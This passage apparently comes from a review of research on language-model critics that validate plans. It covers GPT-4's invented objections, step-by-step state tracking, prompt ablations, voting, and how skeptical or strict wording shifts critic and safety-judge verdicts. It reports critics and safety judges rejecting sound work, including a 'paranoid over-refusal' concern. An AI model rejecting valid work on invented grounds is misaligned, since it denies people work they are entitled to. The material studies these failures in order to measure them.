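Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state exactly what was wrong with each Blocksworld plan. GPT-4 had to name the first impossible step and its unmet preconditions, or the unmet goal conditions if the plan missed the goal. VAL supplied the correct answers.

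| Invalid Blocksworld plans | Rejected | Correct fault named |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with an impossible step | 70 | 8 |
| 100 that miss the goal | 98 | 12 |
| 100 random | 100 | 2 |
| 45 written by GPT-4 | 28 | 2 |

GPT-4 rejected 296 of these plans and correctly explained the fault in 24 of them, or 8%. It rejected 98 of the plans that miss the goal, but in 86 of those cases it did not identify the goal as the problem.

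The critic often made up facts about the state. In a Mystery Blocksworld run that Stechly and colleagues published, the plan starts with "feast object b from object c", which means unstacking b from c. The critic called this step impossible, claiming that the starting conditions did not include "province object b", which means that b is clear. The prompt does list that condition. The plan was invalid, but only from its third step on.

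Three rounds later, when the planner proposed the same opening again, the critic listed the fact as true and rejected the step anyway. The critic also gave inconsistent verdicts on "attack object b", which means picking b up from the table and is impossible because b is on another block. It rejected the step in the third round for the right reason, accepted it in the fifth and sixth, and rejected it again in the seventh.

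In graph colouring, the critic's usual mistake was to report a nonexistent edge between two points of the same colour. Stechly and colleagues found such invented edges in its comments on 72 of 100 correct colourings. They were less common when the colouring had real conflicts, appearing for 52 of 100 colourings with one point recoloured and 26 of 100 random ones. In one printed example with three real conflicts, the critic reported one, missed the other two and added a conflict between two unconnected points.

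In the Game of 24, GPT-4 correctly calculated that 81.6% of the valid expressions equal 24 but labelled only 79.1% of them correct, so it sometimes rejected an expression after calculating its value correctly. When the researchers changed one operation in a valid expression, GPT-4 rejected 92.1% of the results but calculated the value correctly for only 47.5%.

False objections do more harm when the planner acts on them, as GPT-4 did. In the companion study, the researchers told it that a randomly chosen correct edge was wrong, and it recoloured the edge 94% of the time, the same rate as when the error was real.

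### What feedback added, and what fresh attempts added

Because GPT-4's explanations were so poor, both studies tested whether better ones would make the loop work. They replaced the critic with a sound checker and varied the detail of its feedback. The checker reported only that the plan was wrong, identified the first error, or listed every error. It was VAL for Blocksworld and a short program for the other puzzles.

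Stechly and colleagues then removed all feedback. They repeatedly gave GPT-4 the original prompt, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. As a control without a checker, they took the most common of 15 answers. The table shows how many of 100 problems each method solved.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
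|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as critic | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker, all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound checker, 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

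Fresh attempts without feedback produced most of the improvement that feedback did. In graph colouring, 15 fresh attempts did slightly better than any kind of feedback. In Blocksworld, 15 fresh attempts solved 28 more problems than a single attempt, which is 60% of the improvement from VAL's best feedback. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens each, because the prompt doesn't grow with each round.

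Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters much less than earlier work had claimed. This fits their results in three domains but not in Blocksworld, where 87 of 100 problems were solved when the feedback named the first error, against 60 when VAL reported only that the plan was wrong. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller gap in the same direction, 43 of 50 against 37, and had called the effect minimal. An accurate explanation therefore seems to help in Blocksworld, even though GPT-4 rarely supplied one.

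The Blocksworld column also suggests that self-critique had some effect in 2023. The loop with GPT-4 as critic solved 55 problems. Taking the most common of 15 plans solved 42, hardly more than a single attempt, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. The critic's verdicts probably contributed, although the planner in the loop also saw its earlier drafts, which could also have helped.

Generating fifteen plans is useful only if something can identify a valid one. In these experiments a program did that, so the success of fresh attempts gives little reason to expect them to help on tasks without an external checker.

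### Is checking a plan easier than writing one?

Self-critique makes sense only if a model can judge a plan better than it can write one. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) traces the belief that models can do this to two sources. One is an analogy with people, who sometimes catch their own mistakes on a second reading. The other is computational complexity. For problems in the class NP, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but for the hardest of them, such as graph colouring, nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly. Checking a colouring in the tests above meant comparing the colours at the two ends of about 24 edges, whereas finding one can mean trying very many combinations.

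Kambhampati replies that the difference in complexity between finding and checking a solution has little to do with language models. Complexity theory compares how much work algorithms must do to guarantee an answer, and in his view a language model runs neither the algorithm for finding a solution nor the one for checking it. He says it does "approximate retrieval", building a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text. If a model produces verdicts the same way it produces plans, there is no reason to expect the verdicts to be more reliable. Their accuracy should depend more on how familiar the problem looks than on how many steps the check takes.

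The results for Mystery Blocksworld fit his reply well. The check is exactly as long as in ordinary Blocksworld, yet GPT-4's discrimination fell from 0.66 to 0.02 when unfamiliar words replaced the usual ones. The graph colouring result also counts against the complexity argument, because the check is very simple and GPT-4 still did no better than chance.

The reply can be overstated. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* cites the group's 2023 results for the claim that models are no better at verifying plans than at generating them. In the Game of 24, however, GPT-4 found a valid expression for only 5% of the problems in one attempt, but its discrimination as a critic was 0.69. Guessing would score close to zero on both measures, so GPT-4 was plainly better at checking expressions than at finding them.

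Self-critique still failed in the Game of 24. So few drafts were valid that a critic approving a tenth of the invalid ones would approve more invalid drafts than valid ones. Even where checking an answer is easier than writing one, the critic may not be accurate enough for self-critique to work.

Blocksworld is a weaker test of the complexity argument than its popularity might suggest, because valid plans are easy to write as well as to check. A solver can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This works, though the plan will often be longer than necessary.

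*Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that the difficulty of a problem mainly affects whether a model recognises correct solutions, while the ability of the model that wrote a solution affects how easy its errors are to detect. Models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at checking solutions, but the strength of this relationship depends on the difficulty of the problem. The finding about errors fits the Blocksworld results, where GPT-4 caught every random plan but missed more than a third of the invalid plans it had written itself.

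Kambhampati also suggests why people had overlooked the weakness of self-critique. Many early claims that it works came from tasks such as improving an essay, where no program can check whether the critic was right. Without a sound checker, it was hard to show that the criticism had helped, and people could easily assume that a model was as good a critic as any.

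## Having the critic work through every action

In the 2023–24 studies, GPT-4 often lost track of the state while judging a plan. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead had the critic write down the state after every action. They published their paper in December 2025 but tested models from October 2024.

One model does all the work in their loop. It drafts a plan, judges the draft in a separate prompt and, if it finds fault, drafts again with its earlier plans and critiques in view. The loop ends when the critic approves a plan or after 11 drafts, and VAL grades the last one. For each action in the plan, the critic must:

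1. take the action's preconditions from the domain definition;
2. check whether they hold in the current state;
3. apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The flawed six-action plan for the Sussman anomaly stacks A on B before moving B. The first three actions pass. For step 4, "stack A on B", the critic recalls that the hand must hold A and that B must be clear, and both are true. It then writes the next state: A is on B, B and C are on the table, the hand is empty, and only A and C are clear. For step 5, "pick up B", the critic recalls that B must be clear, but B is not clear in the state it has just written. It can now reject the plan and tell the planner why.

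Bohnet and colleagues show a run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro makes almost the same mistake. The first draft tries to pick up a block that has another block on it. The second tries to unstack a block from the middle of a tower. The third reaches the goal after six steps but then tries to pick up from the table a block that is on another block. The critic names the right step and the right precondition each time, which GPT-4 seldom managed, but it still makes errors in tracking the state. In its last critique, one state lists the same block as both clear and not clear, which does no harm only because no later step depends on that block.

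### Results on models of October 2024

The main tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro. Besides Blocksworld, they included logistics problems, where trucks and planes deliver packages, and grid problems, where a robot uses keys to move through rooms. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The last column compares the improvement from self-critique with the improvement when VAL did the checking.

| Test | One attempt | Self-critique | VAL as checker | Share of VAL's gain |
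|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 70% |
| Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 79% |
| Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 30% |

When the critic judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict, the score rose to 89.3% on the smaller Blocksworld problems and 37.8% on Mystery Blocksworld. VAL, a perfect checker, brought the Mystery Blocksworld score only to 37.3%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the main obstacle for Gemini was now the planner. GPT-4 had been nearly useless as a critic on those problems.

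Some of the improvement may come from the newer model rather than the procedure. Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the critique templates of Stechly and colleagues and a single example for the planner. With the problems in English, self-critique raised the score from 18.5% to 19.2% when the prompt didn't request step-by-step reasoning, and from 20.3% to 29.7% when it did. With the problems in PDDL, the gains were 7 percentage points without that request and 26 with it. The newer model was therefore not enough by itself, and both the instructions and the way the problem was written mattered.

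The procedure also worked with other large models. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, GPT-4o went from 42.8% to 64.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model from Google, improved modestly in logistics and not at all in Blocksworld. The instructions help only if the model can carry out the steps reliably.

Results varied enormously across a wider set of domains, each with only 21 problems. Self-critique raised the score from 4.7% to 91.4% in a satellite-scheduling domain, but only from 0% to 7.6% in one about planetary rovers. The planner had a single example in these tests, so part of the larger gains may come from more chances to produce a usable plan.

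### What each part of the prompt added

The most useful experiment for someone writing a critic's instructions is an ablation in which the researchers removed parts of the prompt one after another. They used 1,000 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks. The table lists the prompts in reverse order, from the barest to the fullest.

| Critique prompt | First draft valid | Last draft valid | Model calls |
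|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate "carefully" and reason step by step | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 |
| Verify each action and omit none | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Add the three-step procedure | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Add the domain definition | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Add eight worked examples | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| Add a second vote | 56.1% | 84.5% | 12,200 |
| Use five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14,000 |

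The simplest prompt requested a careful evaluation and a chain of thought but didn't specify what to check. Scores rose by 1.4 points with this prompt, about as much as first-draft scores vary between runs.

The next prompt replaced the chain-of-thought wording with an instruction to verify every action without stopping early, which brought the score to 64.0%. It gave the critic no new information about Blocksworld and did not explain how to verify an action, so checking the whole plan seems to help by itself.

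The three-step procedure added another 10.4 points, the largest gain in the table. The critic's prompt still contained no rules, even though the first step refers to a domain definition, so the model had to recall the preconditions from its training. That is feasible for a toy problem as well known as Blocksworld. Supplying the definition added 5.1 points. I expect this gain to be larger for an unfamiliar procedure, such as a company's refund policy, because a model can't recall rules it has never seen.

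The eight worked examples added 0.2 points, no measurable gain. Bohnet and colleagues also tried the prompt without examples using more random sampling, and it scored 76.1% and 78.2% instead of 79.5%, so differences of two or three points between rows mean little. The order of removal also matters, because the table shows only what the domain definition added to a critic that already had the procedure.

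The first row of the ablation shows that the critic was almost useless when the prompt asked for care without saying what to check. This suggests that procedure matters more than tone, but the ablation did not test tone. Every prompt contained the word "carefully", so the effect of that word is unknown, and no prompt told the critic to doubt the plan, presume it was wrong or look for faults.

The scores also measure the performance of the whole loop, not the critic's ability to tell correct plans from incorrect ones. If each draft took one call to write and one to judge, the planner wrote about 1.7 drafts per problem with the barest prompt and about 3 with the prompt that included the domain definition. The fuller prompts therefore made the critic reject more drafts, which alone can raise the final score because each rejection gives the planner another attempt.

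A general shift toward rejection is still an unlikely explanation. In the error analysis by Bohnet and colleagues, the critic very rarely rejected a valid plan, and its most frequent error was still accepting a flawed one. The additional rejections must therefore have been mostly of flawed drafts, which means the critic got better at telling flawed plans from valid ones. Measuring the catch rate and false rejection rate for each prompt on the same set of plans would settle the question.

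### Voting over repeated critiques

Voting helps when a critic's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose that a single critique wrongly approves a certain flawed plan 20% of the time and wrongly rejects a certain sound plan 5% of the time, and that repeated critiques are independent. The error rates then depend on the voting rule:

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
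| One critique | 20% | 5% |
| Two critiques, both must approve | 4% | 9.8% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 0.1% |

A majority vote of five reduces both false acceptances and false rejections. Requiring two approvals reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so it works partly by making the critic stricter.

Bohnet and colleagues counted a tie as a rejection, so their two-vote critic accepted a plan only if both votes approved it, which made it stricter than their five-vote critic. The two critics scored about the same, 84.5% with two votes and 84.6% with five. The paper's formula for the number of calls implies about 4.1 drafts per problem with two votes and 2.3 with five, so the two-vote critic apparently rejected far more drafts. This strictness does little harm when the planner can write another valid plan, but it would do more if each rejection stopped an agent or called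 in a person.

Voting does not correct a mistake that the critic makes every time. In Mohammadi's support-desk test, all three samples usually missed the same invented promises. A developer can check whether a critic's mistakes are this consistent by running it several times on a few flawed items and seeing whether the verdicts differ.

### Why writing out the state helps

A critic that gives its verdict straight away has to work out every intermediate state internally. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied when transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can do this. They asked whether a transformer trained on short plans can validate longer ones.

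They proved that it can if every effect of an action always changes the fact it concerns. Blocksworld has this property. For example, picking up a block makes the hand non-empty, and the hand was always empty before. The model can then tell whether a fact holds by counting. It starts at 1 if the fact was initially true and at 0 otherwise, adds 1 for each action that makes the fact true and subtracts 1 for each that makes it false. In the flawed plan, the count for "B is clear" starts at 1 and drops to 0 once A is on B, so picking up B is impossible. The result also holds when the longer plans involve more objects than the model saw in training.

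Counting fails when an action can make a fact true when it already is. Sarrof and colleagues give the example of a bag of coloured balls, where one action adds a ball of a given colour and another removes all balls of that colour. If two actions each add a red ball and a third removes them both, the count is 1, but the bag contains no red balls. The model has to identify the last action that changed the fact. The theory predicts that transformers won't learn to handle longer plans in some domains of this kind, and in some where an action's effects depend on the state. Experiments with small trained models agreed with the theory.

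In ordinary work, many actions may change nothing, such as saving a file that is already saved. Writing out the state should help with these because the critic then needs only the previous state and the next action. However, the proofs do not cover that case, and the small models in the experiments are very different from a large model that reasons at length.

Developers can also train a model to follow the procedure. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) describes PDDL-INSTRUCT, which trains models on chains of reasoning that check preconditions and apply effects. The trained models produced valid plans for up to 94% of problems in standard domains, but this figure doesn't measure how well they judge other plans.

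### Current models plan much better

Models have become much better at planning since Bohnet and colleagues ran their tests. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems in eight domains. The hardest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, more than the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, a conventional program that had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. GPT-5 solved 205, and one of its valid plans had 1,729 steps. Among older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

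The best models can now solve many planning problems even when the names are disguised. When random strings replaced all names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, though GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names.

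Some recent results are weaker. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on Mystery Blocksworld of 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash but 33.3% for GPT-5.4. Across four such planning tests, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77%. Such a large gap in favour of the smaller model suggests that settings or grading affected the results. A language model graded each plan by comparing it with a reference answer.

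None of this shows how well the models can judge a plan, because Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check every plan and did not ask the models which of their answers were valid. A planner can also avoid difficult checks by choosing a safe method, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in Blocksworld by putting every block on the table first. A critic has to judge whatever plan it receives, including one that interleaves its steps in a confusing order.

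### How well current models validate plans

Direct measurements of validation are scarcer. Ramani and colleagues asked models for a plain verdict on PlanBench plans. Their published figures make it possible to work out both error rates:

| Model | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 32.0% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.99 |

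GPT-4o was much too strict, even without being told to be skeptical. GPT-5 made almost no errors of either kind, even with little reasoning. However, these plans are short. According to Corrêa and colleagues, PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

In *ACPBench Hard* (2025), Kokel, Katz and colleagues set a more demanding task in 13 domains. They replaced one action in each valid plan with an impossible one and asked the model for the position of the first impossible action. In an earlier multiple-choice version, *ACPBench* (2024), GPT-4o scored 52.5% on plan validation, its lowest result on any of the seven tasks.

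On the harder version, OpenAI's o1-mini named the right position in 78% of cases, GPT-4o in 62% and o1-preview in only 26%. The low score for o1-preview is misleading because 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position, so about 90% of all its answers were within one step of the flaw. Most models also had only 1,000 tokens for their answers, which leaves a reasoning model little room to track the state.

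Newer models with more room to reason have done better. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 130 questions to open-weight models that could reason for many thousands of tokens. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 12B both scored 93.1%, even though Gemma 4 12B is less than half the size of the Gemma model that gained nothing from self-critique in Blocksworld. When the models had to write a Python program to check the plan instead of reading it themselves, their scores fell to 55.4% and 28.5%.

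The task is seriously limited as a test of critics because every plan in it contains an impossible action, and the model is told this. It measures whether a model can locate a flaw, but not whether it would wrongly reject a valid plan. It also leaves out plans whose actions are all possible but that don't reach the goal.

Huang and colleagues found statistical evidence that validating plans and exploring possibilities draw on different abilities. Across their models, performance on validation correlated with performance on listing the possible actions and predicting an action's effects, and all three improved with model size and longer reasoning. Performance on questions about what can ever happen in a domain barely improved. Qwen3.5 27B found 93.1% of the impossible steps, but succeeded in only 6.9% of cases when asked to name an action that would never become possible. A critic built on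 this model might check a given plan well but judge poorly whether any plan could reach the goal.

They also found that a model's answers can be less accurate than its internal activations would allow. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. The gap was widest for predicting an action's effects, which is the third step of the critic's procedure. This gap may be one reason the instructions matter so much, though these averages include small models and runs without reasoning.

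Long plans remain the largest gap in the evidence. None of these validation tests gave a frontier model a plan of several hundred steps or one with disguised names. Even rare errors add up over a long plan. If a critic wrongly objects to one sound action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will approve about 98% of sound plans with 16 steps, 82% of those with 200 steps and 37% of those with 1,000. A developer whose agents write long plans should therefore test the critic on sound plans of that length as well as on flawed ones.

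## Instructing the critic to be skeptical

When a critic approves bad plans, an obvious response is to tell it to be more skeptical. No published study appears to have tested this directly on plans or agent trajectories without an external checker. A direct test would run one critic on the same flawed and sound items, with and without the skeptical wording, and report how often it approved flawed items and rejected sound ones. Studies of related tasks suggest that wording that only adds doubt mostly makes a critic reject more. Critics seem to get better at telling flawed work from sound work when the instructions add something to check and the critic is able to check it.

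### Five instructions that all sound skeptical

"Be skeptical" can mean at least five different things. In the table, each is a line added to the same basic prompt. That prompt contains the Blocksworld rules, the starting state of the Sussman anomaly, the goal, a six-action plan and the question of whether the plan is valid.

| Instruction | Example line | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | "Evaluate this plan carefully before you answer." | Perhaps the effort |
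| Apply a stricter standard | "Approve the plan only if you are certain that it works." | The evidence needed for approval |
| Presume the work is wrong | "Assume that this plan contains an error unless you can show that it does not." | The verdict when in doubt |
| Play a fault-finder | "You are a hostile reviewer. Your job is to find what is wrong with this plan." | The role and the aim of the search |
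| Reject only with a named fault | "Reject the plan only if you can name the first impossible action and its missing precondition, or the part of the goal that the plan misses." | What a rejection must contain |

Of the five rules, only the named-fault rule gives the critic a definite new task, and only it makes rejection harder. For the flawed plan, the correct answer is that step 5 picks up B while A is on top of it. The sound plan has no such step, so a critic that follows the rule accurately has to approve it.

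Casting the critic as a fault-finder doesn't tell it how to find faults. It may also encourage false objections, because finding nothing wrong doesn't fit the role well. Asking the critic to be careful doesn't tell it what to check either. The simplest prompt that Bohnet and colleagues tried asked the critic to "carefully evaluate the plan", and it barely improved their planning loop.

A stricter standard means different things in different tasks. A Blocksworld plan is either valid or not, so a stricter critic can only demand more certainty before accepting it. A safety policy can also be made stricter by forbidding more. This may change the correct verdict on a trajectory, so a critic that rejects more trajectories may simply be following the new policy.

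Telling the critic to presume an error affects its verdict in cases where it can't decide. This instruction contains no factual claim about the plan, unlike a false report that the plan has already failed.

Real prompts often tell the critic both to presume an error and to follow a checking procedure, as in "Assume the plan is wrong until you have checked every action's preconditions." If a critic did better with that prompt, the procedure alone might explain the improvement.

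### A lower threshold or better checking

Skeptical wording could raise the catch rate by lowering the critic's threshold or by making it check more thoroughly. Suppose that with a neutral prompt the critic catches 50% of flawed plans and rejects 16% of sound ones:

| Prompt and effect | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 16% | 34 points | 1 | 0.5 |
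| Skeptical, only the threshold moves | 84% | 50% | 34 points | 1 | −0.5 |
| Skeptical, the checking improves | 84% | 16% | 68 points | 2 | 0 |

The catch rate rises by 34 points in both skeptical cases, but when only the threshold moves, the false rejection rate also rises by 34 points.

A rise in discrimination from 34 to 38 points could still come from a threshold shift alone, because the critic would score 38 points at c = 0 with the same d′.

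Telling the critic to be skeptical could also make its verdicts worse. Suppose it responds by inventing a fault in a random 40% of the plans it would otherwise have approved. It then catches 70% of flawed plans but rejects about 50% of sound ones, so its discrimination, the difference between those two rates, falls to 20 points.

Telling these cases apart with clean twins takes a fair number of items. With 100 pairs and a critic near d′ = 1, the margin of error on a change in d′ is about ±0.5 if the two sets of verdicts are independent, so an improvement from 1 to 1.5 would be barely detectable.

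### The nearest evidence on plans

*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) tests whether models can plan in a simulated grid world. Failed responses contained more signs of checking than successful ones, judging by how often words such as "check" and "block" appeared. The paper therefore predicts that asking only for more careful checking would not help, but it does not test this. The prediction is also about models writing plans, not critics judging them.

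*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports the closest experiment with a critic. Language models reviewed the planned actions of an online shop's customer-service agent before the agent carried them out. The critic read one to eight actions at a time, and each flawed set differed from its correct version in one action, such as exchanging a product for a version the customer had not requested.

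Their prompt already told the critic to reject only for a specific fault at a specific step, and never because it was uncertain or the plan looked unfinished. Llama 3.3 70B still rejected 13 of 31 sound items when it read one action, and 29 of 31 when it read eight. When it read few actions, most of its false rejections alleged a mismatch in an action's details or preconditions, and many of these mismatches did not exist. Requiring the critic to name a fault cannot stop it from naming an imaginary one, although it does produce an objection that someone can check.

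Han and colleagues then added four worked examples to the prompt, two ending in approval and two in rejection. They tested both versions on 159 flawed and 26 sound items:

| Actions read | Caught / falsely rejected, no examples | Discrimination | Caught / falsely rejected, four examples | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% / 42.3% | 0.33 | 62.3% / 0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 77.4% / 19.2% | 0.58 | 72.3% / 19.2% | 0.53 |
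| 3 | 89.9% / 50.0% | 0.40 | 79.9% / 46.2% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 93.1% / 80.8% | 0.12 | 79.2% / 46.2% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 96.9% / 92.3% | 0.05 | 78.6% / 38.5% | 0.40 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the examples only made the critic more likely to approve, but their figures don't entirely fit that conclusion. When the critic read one action, its catch rate fell to 62%. If only its approval threshold had shifted, it should still have rejected about 28% of the sound items, or 7 of 26, but it rejected none. Discrimination also rose when the critic read five or eight actions, though it fell slightly at two and three. There were only 26 sound items, too few to settle whether the checking improved.

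It is hard to predict whether a prompt will make a critic stricter or more lenient. When Llama read eight actions, the two approval examples alone cut false rejections by 62 points and catches by 22. The two rejection examples alone also cut false rejections, by 38 points, though one might expect them to make the critic stricter. Meaningless filler of the same length as the four examples had no effect on false rejections.

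### How wording changes strictness in other tasks

Citation checking provides some of the clearest figures. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked models whether bibliography entries were genuine. One experiment used 81 fabricated or faulty entries and 69 valid ones, with four versions of the prompt. None was skeptical in tone. The default prompt listed the types of fault that an entry might have, and another version left the list out:

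| Model | Fault list? | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 74.4% | 10.1% | 0.64 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| | yes | 90.9% | 12.1% | 0.79 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | no | 80.2% | 42.0% | 0.38 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| | yes | 91.4% | 58.0% | 0.33 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | 93.8% | 76.8% | 0.17 | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| | yes | 97.5% | 89.9% | 0.08 | 0.7 | −1.6 |
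| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 37.0% | 8.7% | 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| | yes | 46.9% | 13.0% | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The list raised the catch rate of all four models. For three of them, it also raised false rejections and left d′ almost unchanged, as a threshold shift would. Only Sonnet seems to have become better at telling real entries from false ones, and even that is uncertain with 150 entries.

The other two versions shortened the instructions or encouraged the model to answer "uncertain". GPT-5.1's false rejection rate ranged from 21% to 58% across the four versions. The most favourable wording lowered it by 37 percentage points from the default, compared with 30 for DeepSeek, 11 for Sonnet and 4 for Gemini. Some of this reduction came from models declining to answer, since GPT-5.1 gave no verdict on 19% of entries when the prompt encouraged "uncertain" answers.

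Kim and colleagues also used a program to search for a better prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The program repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept versions that scored well on both kinds of error. On 831 new entries, the winning prompt lowered the false rejection rate from 46.8% to 22.4% and the catch rate from 87.1% to 74.6%. That moves c from about −0.5 to 0.05, while d′ rises only from 1.2 to 1.4. Although the search could have chosen almost any wording, it helped mainly by correcting the model's bias toward rejecting entries. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a d′ of about 2.1 on the same entries with the default prompt, so switching models improved d′ far more than the prompt search did.

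This task is quite different from checking a Blocksworld plan, where the prompt supplies all the facts. A model without database access has to rely on memory to judge whether a paper exists, because it can't find out by reading the prompt more carefully.

A larger comparison, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), found a similar trade-off between the two kinds of error. It tested 60 judge designs, which combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges decided whether answers to 600 very hard exam questions were correct. The longest prompt added principles, a step-by-step procedure and examples, but did not tell the judge to be skeptical.

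Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely depended on the prompt. But the share of errors that were false acceptances, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call leniency, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. It fell for nine of the ten models. At the average accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, about 17 of these would be false acceptances and 4 false rejections, compared with 11 and 10 with the longest.

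The judges in that study only had to compare two answers because they were given the verified answer, which a critic of plans doesn't have. The experiment still shows that a more detailed prompt can make a judge stricter, even without an instruction to be strict.

### Stricter policies for judging trajectories

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked five models whether each of 200 real agent trajectories was safe, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Both policies covered the same risks, but the strict one used phrases such as "any violation" where the lenient one used "clear and significant violations".

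Depending on the model, 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed between the strict and lenient policies. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from unsafe under the strict policy to safe under the lenient one. An instruction to apply a stricter standard clearly shifts models' verdicts in the intended direction.

That doesn't show whether the stricter verdicts were better, because each policy sets its own standard of what is safe. Human labels give a rough idea of whether the models changed too many verdicts. The trajectories came from a benchmark that people had labeled under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the two labels differed for half of the larger sample that Weng and colleagues drew. If the 200 trajectories split the same way, 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141 and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 64. The comparison is loose, however, because the people and the models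 did not apply identical policies.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a presumption that the work is wrong. They took a policy that listed the conditions for an unsafe verdict first and rewrote it to list the conditions for a safe verdict first, which can change the default in borderline cases. Beyond the changes seen when rerunning the same prompt, the rewrite changed 9.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts but only 0.6% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested. Three of the four smaller models shifted noticeably toward "safe". Newer and stronger models may therefore react less to a changed presumption, though one model is weak evidence.

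Even irrelevant additions to the policy (version numbers and notes from a review committee) changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Any test of an instruction to be skeptical should therefore include a control prompt that replaces the instruction with an irrelevant sentence. Otherwise the tester may credit the skepticism with a change that any official-sounding addition would have caused.

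### Skeptical personas and hostile reviewers

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) gives a skeptical persona to the model answering the question, not to the judge. The judge, which has no answer key, checks whether the answer follows from the model's own reasoning. If the answer fails this check, the model tries again as a "highly skeptical, rigorous reasoner" that must ignore hints from the user. It also receives the judge's criticism and has to set out its reasoning in a more structured form.

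Chang warns that too skeptical a tone can lead to "paranoid over-refusal". He uses "paranoia tax" for a related problem, in which the judge rejects short but valid reasoning. His remedy is to give the judge few rules and not demand unnecessary proofs. He reports no measured rate for this problem, and his judge had a neutral prompt. He did not test the persona separately from the other changes, so his results can't show what it contributed.

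Tests of the whole method suggest that a stricter system also rejects some correct information. Chang gave GPT-5.1 500 school-level maths problems, once with a wrong hint and once with a correct one. With his method, the model adopted none of the wrong hints but rejected 12% of the correct ones. Four other methods adopted between 8% and 11% of the wrong hints and rejected no correct ones. If we treat hints as items to judge, his method has a discrimination of 0.88, against 0.89 to 0.92 for the others, so it was stricter but no better at telling good hints from bad.

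It still produced more correct answers, 90.5% compared with 84% to 86%. When the model rejected a correct hint, it worked out the answer again, so the main downside was extra computation.

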